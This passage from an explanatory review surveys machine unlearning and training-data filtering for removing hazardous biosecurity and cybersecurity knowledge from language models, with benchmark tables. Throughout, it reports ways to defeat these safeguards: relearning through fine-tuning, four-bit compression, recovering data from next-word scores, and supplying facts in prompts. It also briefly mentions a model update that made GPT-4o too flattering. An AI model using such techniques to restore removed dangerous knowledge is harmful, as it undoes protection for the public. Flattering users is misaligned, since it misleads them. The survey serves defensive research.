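Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that T steps of relearning will reverse:

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction in question and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Ten times as many steps would raise the 2% to about 21%. The formula treats the network as roughly linear, so it is only a guide.

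Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation and the dominant directions before calculating the forget loss, so the loss mostly changes the minor components. The researchers added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers at right angles to their original values. They also tried it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead.

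The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%. To test relearning, Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning on four-fifths of the facts and testing on the rest.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
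| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU does little by itself. Most of the improvement in MLP Breaking came from CIR, and adding MCU then lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. MCU looks better when Xiao and colleagues measure how much the score rose during relearning, because adding it to CIR cut the rise from 17.0 points to 5.7. But half of that reduction comes from a higher score before relearning.

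Still, 31.6% is a good result for a test that undid most earlier methods, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. The combination did even better on the biosecurity questions, ending at 26.4%. But when Xiao and colleagues left out the step that subtracts the average activation, the biosecurity score after relearning was 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone. They leave compression and cleverly worded prompts to future work.

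### Changes large enough to survive compression

Compression to four bits can undo unlearning because the changes to most weights are too small to survive rounding. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how small. If unlearning changes n weights and may raise the loss on the retain set by at most ε, the typical change to a weight is limited to about

√(2ε / (nF)),

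where F measures how sensitive the retain loss is to a typical weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, ε = 0.02 and F = 1, the limit is 0.0000022. The narrowest gap between neighbouring values in a common four-bit format is about 0.00084, some 380 times larger. Rounding therefore sends nearly every weight to the value it would have had without unlearning.

Changing fewer weights allows larger changes to each, but by this formula a change would survive rounding only if unlearning touched no more than about 57,000 of the 8 billion. Their method, MANSU, changes far more than that and enlarges the changes afterwards. It works in three steps:

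1. It traces which of the model's layers contribute most to the answers it should forget, and selects about 3% of the weights.
2. It runs gradient ascent on those weights, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, and leaves alone the 1% of them that matter most for that set.
3. It enlarges every change that is smaller than the rounding gap until it is as large as the gap.

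A weight that moved by 0.000002 in the second step would therefore move 420 times as far after the third. According to the formula, moving so many weights that far should badly damage the model, but it didn't. The formula is therefore at best a rough guide to how much a model's weights can change before it stops working well.

On WMDP's biosecurity questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored as follows:

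| Method | Full precision | 4 bits | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Compression made MANSU's forgetting slightly stronger instead of reversing it, and the same happened on three other benchmarks and on a Qwen model. But a score of 43% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. Allowing for guesses, the model could still answer about 24% of the questions, down from 68%. On the Qwen model, MANSU lowered the score only from 80.3% to 61.7%. NPO came close to MANSU in every column of the table, and its forgetting also lasted through compression.

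MANSU guarantees that each enlarged change alters the compressed weight, but not that the altered weights no longer hold the knowledge or that fine-tuning can't restore it. As a further check, Sadhu and colleagues repeat the tracing on the unlearned model to see whether the part of the network that supplied the answers has broken up. It had after MANSU, but LUNAR, which redirects the model's activations, left it almost unchanged. A model wrecked by unlearning can also score highly on this check, so the result means little without tests of the model's other abilities.

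### Knowledge spread across the network

MANSU would work best if each piece of knowledge had its own small group of weights. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, however, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) observe that nearly every weight matters at least a little for both the forget set and the retain set. They rank weights by how much more active their inputs are on forget texts than on retain texts, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. The size of a weight's gradient depends on how active its input is, so if the input is inactive on harmless texts, fine-tuning on those texts can't move the weight away from zero.

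This made the unlearning last. On the cybersecurity questions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set left it at 41.7%. The same fine-tuning took an RMU model from 47.9% back to 55.2%. But removing the weights also cut the Qwen model's general knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the model still scored far above chance on cybersecurity. The protection is also weaker against fine-tuning on forget texts, because these make the silent inputs active again.

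A better understanding of which parts of a network hold which knowledge might make removal more precise. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts that people can understand. In a Llama model, one neuron helps produce the name "John" in response to questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the last of the four Gospels. Switching it off to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

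Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and his working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, an engineer who fully understood the "John" neuron would still have to decide whether to keep it.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain completely how models work by breaking them down into understandable parts. This has proven difficult, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour. Unlearning doesn't require a complete account of how a model works, but without one it is hard to show that no other copy of a fact remains.

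### When useful and harmful knowledge overlap

All these methods need someone to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that this is often impossible for hazardous knowledge. An ability that arises from combining other abilities, such as understanding language and reasoning, may have no part that a developer could remove without harming something else.

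In computer security, for example, a programmer can't write secure software without understanding how attackers break into insecure software, so a model that lost all knowledge of attacks would also be bad at defending against them. Barez and colleagues point out that it might then miss vulnerabilities and introduce them into other people's programs. Its safeguards may depend on the same knowledge, since a model will struggle to refuse a dangerous request it can't recognise.

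The experiments show some of this damage. After CUT, a model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. MANSU lowered the Llama model's score from 76.3% to 52.3% on a set of biosecurity questions it was supposed to still be able to answer, nearly as far as its score on the questions it was supposed to forget.

Barez and colleagues report no experiments of their own. The overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge also varies a great deal by subject. Few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a model could lose that knowledge without much harm to ordinary users, but many programmers need to know how common attacks work. Lee and colleagues' small model lost the ability to multiply but kept most of its ability to add. The objection is strongest where the same explanation would help both an attacker and a defender.

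### Facts that a model can infer again

Removing a fact may achieve little if the model can infer it from other facts. Suppose the company removes the fact that Susan lives in Philadelphia, but leaves in the facts that she lives next door to Carlos and that Carlos lives in Philadelphia. The company then has three options, and none is good.

The method could also remove one of the other two facts, although nobody requested that and Carlos's address may matter for other questions. If there were five separate ways to work out where Susan lives, the method would have to remove something from each. It could weaken the model's ability to combine facts, but that would ruin the model for most purposes. Or it could train the model not to draw this one conclusion while still drawing all similar ones, which is suppression again, and a differently worded question might get round it.

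A model retrained without the forget set may also be able to infer the missing information from the remaining data, so better unlearning methods won't solve this problem. The problem may grow as models get better at reasoning, because a forget set large enough for one model may leave its successor enough data to infer what was removed.

Barez and colleagues worry that an unlearned model could rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or replace a removed chemical synthesis with another route to a harmful substance, which they suggest might be harder to detect. This is worth testing for, but they give no example of an unlearned model doing either.

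This problem mostly doesn't affect arbitrary facts such as Susan's phone number. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable records rather than broad abilities.

### Repeated requests

A company that removes one person's data may soon get another request. Most unlearning methods do some damage to the model, and the damage adds up if the company starts each time from the already altered model. If every request removed 0.5% of the model's remaining ability, it would have 61% of its original ability after 100 requests and 8% after 500. Real losses may be less regular, but Barez and colleagues warn that they could eventually destabilise a model and erase much of its valuable knowledge.

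Each new round also involves more fine-tuning, usually with ordinary text in the retain set. Fine-tuning on ordinary text can bring forgotten material back, so removing the second person's data might restore some of the first person's. The company would have to repeat its earlier tests after every round. Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model might become resistant to later changes after many cycles of unlearning and retraining, though they offer no evidence that this happens.

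One suggestion is to combine requests, as a company using SISA would, so that one round of unlearning serves many people. Another option is to go back to the original model each time and remove all the data requested so far in a single round. That would stop damage from accumulating over repeated rounds. However, the forget set would keep growing, and the company would have to keep the original model and all the data that people have asked it to remove.

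## Keeping the data out before training

The main alternative to unlearning is data filtering, which removes unwanted material from the training data before the model can learn it. A model trained on filtered data is much like the retrained reference model that unlearning methods try to imitate. However, for a subject such as biological weapons, developers have no list of records to delete, so they have to find the relevant texts among hundreds of millions of others.

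Developers usually filter out unwanted material with a classifier, often a small language model, that scores each text for how likely it is to contain that material. They drop every text that scores above a threshold and train on the rest. A lower threshold catches more unwanted material but also removes more harmless text.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning the biological knowledge that WMDP tests. To avoid running a classifier on everything, they first searched each document for specialist terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A classifier could check the other 8%, and the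 whole process took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped all of that 8%.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't harm their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

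The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text about the filtered subject. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on unwanted texts, as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores, which is consistent with their having no hidden knowledge to recover.

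The longest fine-tuning runs took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined person could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training texts may be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a smaller effect. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to remove, and filtering removed a third of its advantage over guessing.

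The same experiment showed that an accurate classifier can make a bad filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was the best of six classifiers at sorting AI-written test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones.

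### Filtering individual words

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, but a token filter can remove only the unwanted words. In an article about growing vegetables, for example, it could remove a passing mention that E. coli causes food poisoning and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods by trying to keep medicine out of a model while leaving biology in. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

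The researchers first needed labels for individual tokens. They picked out 600 features connected with medicine from a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of these labels.

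Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch". One kind of token filter, called masking, leaves "insert the catheter" in place but doesn't train the model to predict those words. The model still gets them as input when it learns to predict "before lunch", so it may learn a little about how people use them. Another kind, called removal, replaces the three words with placeholders. The model then learns nothing from them, but it trains on a broken sentence.

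Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each filter by its compute slowdown on medical text:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss.

Among the largest models, those trained with tokens removed needed more than 7,000 times as much compute as unfiltered models to predict medical text equally well. Those trained with whole documents removed needed about 30 times as much. Both figures grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones as they got larger.

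These figures can be converted into model sizes because developers usually increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 puts the 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 puts it level with one of little more than 20 million. No model in the main series is that small, so the 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line and is probably less reliable than the 30.

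The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. One generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" in reply to a user. Token removal left the model easy to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model, by contrast, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

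### How robustness changes with model size

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers from the PubMed database until each model predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They did the same with models that had learned medicine normally and then gone through RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing masking took three times as many as RMU, and undoing removal took 13 times as many.

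As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo either filtering or RMU became a smaller share of the original training compute. By this measure, both became easier to undo, but the share fell faster for RMU, so the gap between them widened. RMU is only one unlearning method, and 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about unlearning in general.

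In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test but applied RMU to models whose training data had already been filtered to remove medical documents. The table shows how many PubMed tokens it took to match an unfiltered model.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
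| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering, with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

RMU increased the smaller model's protection by about a third and the larger model's by about half, so its contribution didn't shrink with model size here, though it was small in both cases.

DETER, the method in the last row, interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. Gradient ascent often wrecks a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it works better here because the ordinary training in between supports useful predictions on other text. The larger model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than an unfiltered model's, although its performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

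Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model, and far less than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. But the two tests measure different things, so neither number is a general measure of how long filtering lasts. An unfiltered model trained on web pages isn't tuned to the style of PubMed papers, so a filtered model can probably match the unfiltered model's loss partly by learning that style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialised questions, which requires particular facts.

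### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering lets through any unwanted data that the classifier misses. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by training on the unwanted data but controlling which parameters learn from it. The developer can then delete those parameters.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. The training software then treats each text according to its label:

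1. If the label says "unwanted", the software calculates the gradients as usual but sets them to zero outside the reserved parameters, so only those parameters change.
2. If the label says "safe", it switches off the reserved parameters while the model reads the text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. If there is no clear label, it trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

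After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The third rule lets the method tolerate missing labels. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise, unlabelled texts on the same subject mostly change those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted material. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same texts, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

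Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, compared with 50 steps after RMU and 325 after filtering out the biology articles. Part of this resistance came from the model being slightly worse at everything. In the later stages, it relearned biology at about the same rate as a filtered model that was equally weak on general topics. Training to a given level of general ability also took about 5% more compute.

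*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model with a removable module for each unwanted subject. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everybody else. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering the data requires a new run for each combination.

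With accurate labels, removing modules worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When half the labels were missing, removing the modules left the model as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The modules did better, but they were still far from removing the unwanted knowledge. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

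Gradient routing has to start early in training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested gradient masking on a model that had already finished its original training. It reports that the rest of the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP questions after the reserved part was removed. Masking had kept new knowledge out of the original parameters but hadn't moved the knowledge already there.

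### What filtering can't do

Filtering the training data can't satisfy a deletion request that arrives after training, and filtering mistakes can't be undone by more filtering once the model is trained. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that if an unwanted ability remains after training, the developer has to correct the data and train again.

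Filters also depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, but then loses more useful text. Shilov and colleagues note that at one setting, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Much of the rest is probably biology that a student or doctor might want. Larger models may be able to learn the same things from the remaining text, but nobody has tested this on the largest ones.

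Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request.

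A user can also put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking prevented this by making the models bad at using such passages, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by giving trusted researchers access to a restricted library, without training a second model.

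### What developers say they filter

Most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues add Anthropic to the list, but they found in 2025 that none of the developers explained precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result.

When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. It was less specific in its public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, where it describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety", a phrase that could cover anything from spam to weapons research. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI attributes some of the improvement in alignment to the composition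 of the training data. That suggests it chooses data partly to influence how the model behaves, as well as what it knows.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues explain the purpose and method of Anthropic's experiment in much more detail, but they present it as research and don't say which released models, if any, use the filter. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a leading model's apparent lack of knowledge comes from filtering and how much from training it to refuse.

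### When to filter and when to unlearn

Filtering makes most sense when a developer knows before training which subject to leave out and few users will miss it. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer can't recall the copies. Checking the data adds little to the cost of training. If the subject is useful to some people, or the labels are poor, removable modules may be better once someone shows they work in a large commercial model.

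Unlearning is for problems the developer learns about only after training, such as a deletion request, a poisoned file or a danger that nobody had thought of. It is also the only option for a company that has downloaded someone else's finished model. For image generators, *Pristine Models* (2026) likewise recommends isolating concepts during training if the developer already knows it must restrict them, and using unlearning for restrictions that come later.

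A developer worried about weapons knowledge has good reason to both filter the training data and add a safeguard after training. O'Brien and colleagues got the best protection across their tests by adding circuit breaking to a filtered model, mainly because it helped against prompts that supplied examples or facts. The added safeguard is less useful against fine-tuning, where RMU added little to filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment.

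## Comparing the pace of unlearning with the pace of capabilities

Developers need unlearning for whatever they failed to filter out, and they now release stronger models several times a year. Many researchers think that work on making models safe isn't keeping up. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, describe a "persistent gap between rapidly growing AI capabilities and lagging safety progress". For unlearning, the argument has three premises:

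1. The capabilities of AI models are advancing quickly.
2. Unlearning has advanced slowly towards its own goal, which is removal that lasts.
3. The shortfall matters more as models know more and can do more.

These three premises do not establish that the gap between what models can do and what developers can remove from them is widening, although people who accept all three often conclude that it is. That conclusion depends on a comparison of two rates of progress, which the premises do not provide.

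### How quickly capabilities have advanced

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal, so a model has to explore, remember and plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1%. In early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% on the same setup in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a yearly competition on an older test, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

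Another way to measure progress is by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

AI also does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a rise one-third as large would still be fast.

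Capability is also hard to measure exactly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% with software that OpenAI supplied to connect the model to the puzzles, a difference that Constantin (2026) examines in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This difference doesn't cast much doubt on the first premise, because both scores are far above any model's score in March.

### What unlearning methods promised and what lasted

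Unlearning is an active research subject. Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than 180 papers on unlearning in language models, all published since 2021. Researchers have also made some progress. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the best entries to the 2023 competition beat the existing algorithms, and that the ranking of the leading entries stayed much the same when they varied the scoring. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, see "rapid progress" on language models over two years, but little clarity about what counts as effective unlearning.

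The results look worse when researchers try older methods on newer models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports results for eight methods on four models. RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on unwanted texts, worked on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. It cut Zephyr's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.5% to 27.4%, close to guessing. On Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, the score rose from 81.5% to 83.0%.

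Six of the other methods also left the Qwen model at about 83%. Only Adaptive RMU lowered the score, to 74.5%, and it had almost no effect on Zephyr. Careful tuning for each model might give better results, but a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

New kinds of questions also reveal knowledge that older tests missed. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, warn that a fact may persist through related information after a model has apparently forgotten it. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests for such associations, whereas most benchmarks ask about the forgotten person or thing by name. After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 58% to 69% of the association questions correctly, down from 100%.

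Much of that drop came from general damage to the models. They got only 74% to 77% of the control questions right, so they did 5 to 18 percentage points worse on the material they were supposed to forget. A Llama model seemed to forget more, scoring 35% to 40% on the association questions, but its control score also fell, to between 37% and 52%.

Even an arbitrary fact such as a person's phone number, which ought to be easier to remove than a web of associations, can remain in a model after unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to forget people's postcodes using gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes. The model then gave nonsensical answers and got a forgetting score of 100%, but the researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes from the scores it gave to possible next words.

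New methods keep appearing. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) presents FOM-UL, which changes only selected layers of a model. The table lists it alongside earlier methods.

| Year | Method | What its developers reported | What further tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Substitute answers about Harry Potter | A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 | The model could still answer trivia about the books |
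| 2024 | RMU and its forerunner, CUT | Biosecurity scores fell close to guessing, with little loss of general knowledge | Fine-tuning on five harmless examples raised the score from 29.9% to 62.4%; RMU had no effect on Qwen3-32B |
| 2024 | NPO | A statistical test on TOFU couldn't distinguish the model from a retrained one | Four-bit compression raised a score for reciting Harry Potter from 0.4 to 66.0; changed questions recovered facts in 72.8% of tests, compared with 87.5% without unlearning |
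| 2025 | UNDO | Small models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on filtered data | In the developers' own test on an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, general knowledge fell by 4.88% |
| 2026 | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | The cybersecurity score was 31.6% after relearning, compared with 57.6% before unlearning | The developers left compression and reworded prompts to future work |
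| 2026 | FOM-UL | Adversarial prompts recovered information in 11.6% of tests, compared with 16.5% and 19.8% for two rivals | The developers found that four-bit compression generally weakened unlearning |

The newest methods look best partly because outsiders have had little time to test them. In 2024, RMU and NPO looked about as good as the 2026 methods do now.

Still, the table shows some improvement. Xiao and colleagues ran the same relearning test on RMU and on their own combination of methods, using the same Llama model. Before unlearning, the model scored 32.6 percentage points above guessing on the cybersecurity questions. After unlearning and relearning, it scored 29.6 points above guessing with RMU (91% of its original advantage) and 6.6 points above with the new combination (20%). That is a large gain in about two years, although the method's own developers measured it and tested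 only one way of recovering knowledge.

Tests by outsiders are less encouraging. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other teams tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Part of this difference may come from the units, since 300 steps of 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. Several hundred steps is also better than ordinary unlearning and safety training, which usually fail within dozens. But it is a weak defence against someone with a copy of the model, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

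The second premise therefore needs rewording. Researchers have made fairly quick progress on particular tests, often soon after the tests were published, but much less progress towards removal that holds up under different tests.

### What the expert reviews conclude

The main international reviews of AI safety research take a similar view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that unlearning can make models "substantially safer", while removing some useful abilities, but that it has been "challenging to do robustly". It also says that safeguards' worst-case performance is improving slowly. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

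The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a list of research priorities drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at leading AI companies. It reports some progress in reducing particular hazardous capabilities, but still lists reliable unlearning as a priority for open-weight models, along with tests to confirm that nobody can easily train the dangerous knowledge back in. It describes careful selection and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out" after release.

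These reviews shouldn't count as independent evidence. Stephen Casper, for instance, was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, helped write both editions of the safety report, led the paper on open-weight models, and co-wrote the study that the reviews cite in favour of filtering. The reviews also rely on many of the same relearning experiments. Their agreement shows that the view is mainstream among specialists, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

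The experts' preference for filtering also has exceptions. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

### Why stronger models raise the stakes

The third premise is convincing for hazardous knowledge. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 64.5% on the biosecurity questions and Qwen3-32B scored 81.5%. Without guessing, Zephyr could have answered about 53% of them and Qwen3-32B about 75%. The newer model therefore had more knowledge to remove, and most of the methods removed none of it. Size may also make unlearning harder, as Rathi and Radford found with RMU on much smaller models.

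Stronger models can also do more with what they know. According to the Singapore Consensus, models now do better than experts with PhDs on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse. Such scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, but several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

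The premise is weaker for privacy. A stranger who gets Susan's phone number from a chatbot can call her no matter how capable the chatbot is. A stronger model might infer more about her from other data, but unlearning her messages wouldn't prevent that.

The timing matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, limit who uses the model or withdraw it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the previous version. It can't replace the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people already have, and they were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Anyone with a copy can switch off a separate filter, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights on the day of release.

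Developers of open-weight models don't have long to prepare unlearning. According to the Singapore Consensus, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model might have it as early as April. Before then, researchers would have to find a way to remove the ability and let outsiders try to break the method, and the developer would have to apply it.

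Testing alone can take longer than that. Li and colleagues published CUT in March 2024, and Deeb and Roger published their relearning tests of RMU seven months later. A developer that released a model in the meantime could easily have thought the knowledge was gone. Developers also rarely run such checks themselves. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing before release what the model could do after being fine-tuned for harmful purposes.

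### The problem of a common unit

Claiming that the gap is widening requires measuring capabilities and unlearning on the same scale. The best-known attempt to put safety and capability on one chart is the AI-45° Law, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in 2024. Under the law, developers should stay close to the diagonal, where safety and capability are equal. Sun and colleagues say short departures are tolerable, but staying below the line for long makes a catastrophe more likely, while rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. They add "yellow lines" to warn that capability is starting to outpace safety, and "red lines" for dangers that developers must never allow.

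This is a reasonable goal, but measuring it depends on which tests go on the axes. Using data from a public benchmarking site, Sun and colleagues show that leading models score much higher on capability than on safety. But a score of 80% on a capability test and 60% on a safety test may mean only that the safety test was harder. The result can also easily change with the test setup. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, one with the standard setup and one with OpenAI's. If the model scored 80% on some safety test, it would be above the diagonal with the standard setup and below it with OpenAI's.

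Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the problem more formally. They write the gap at time t as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

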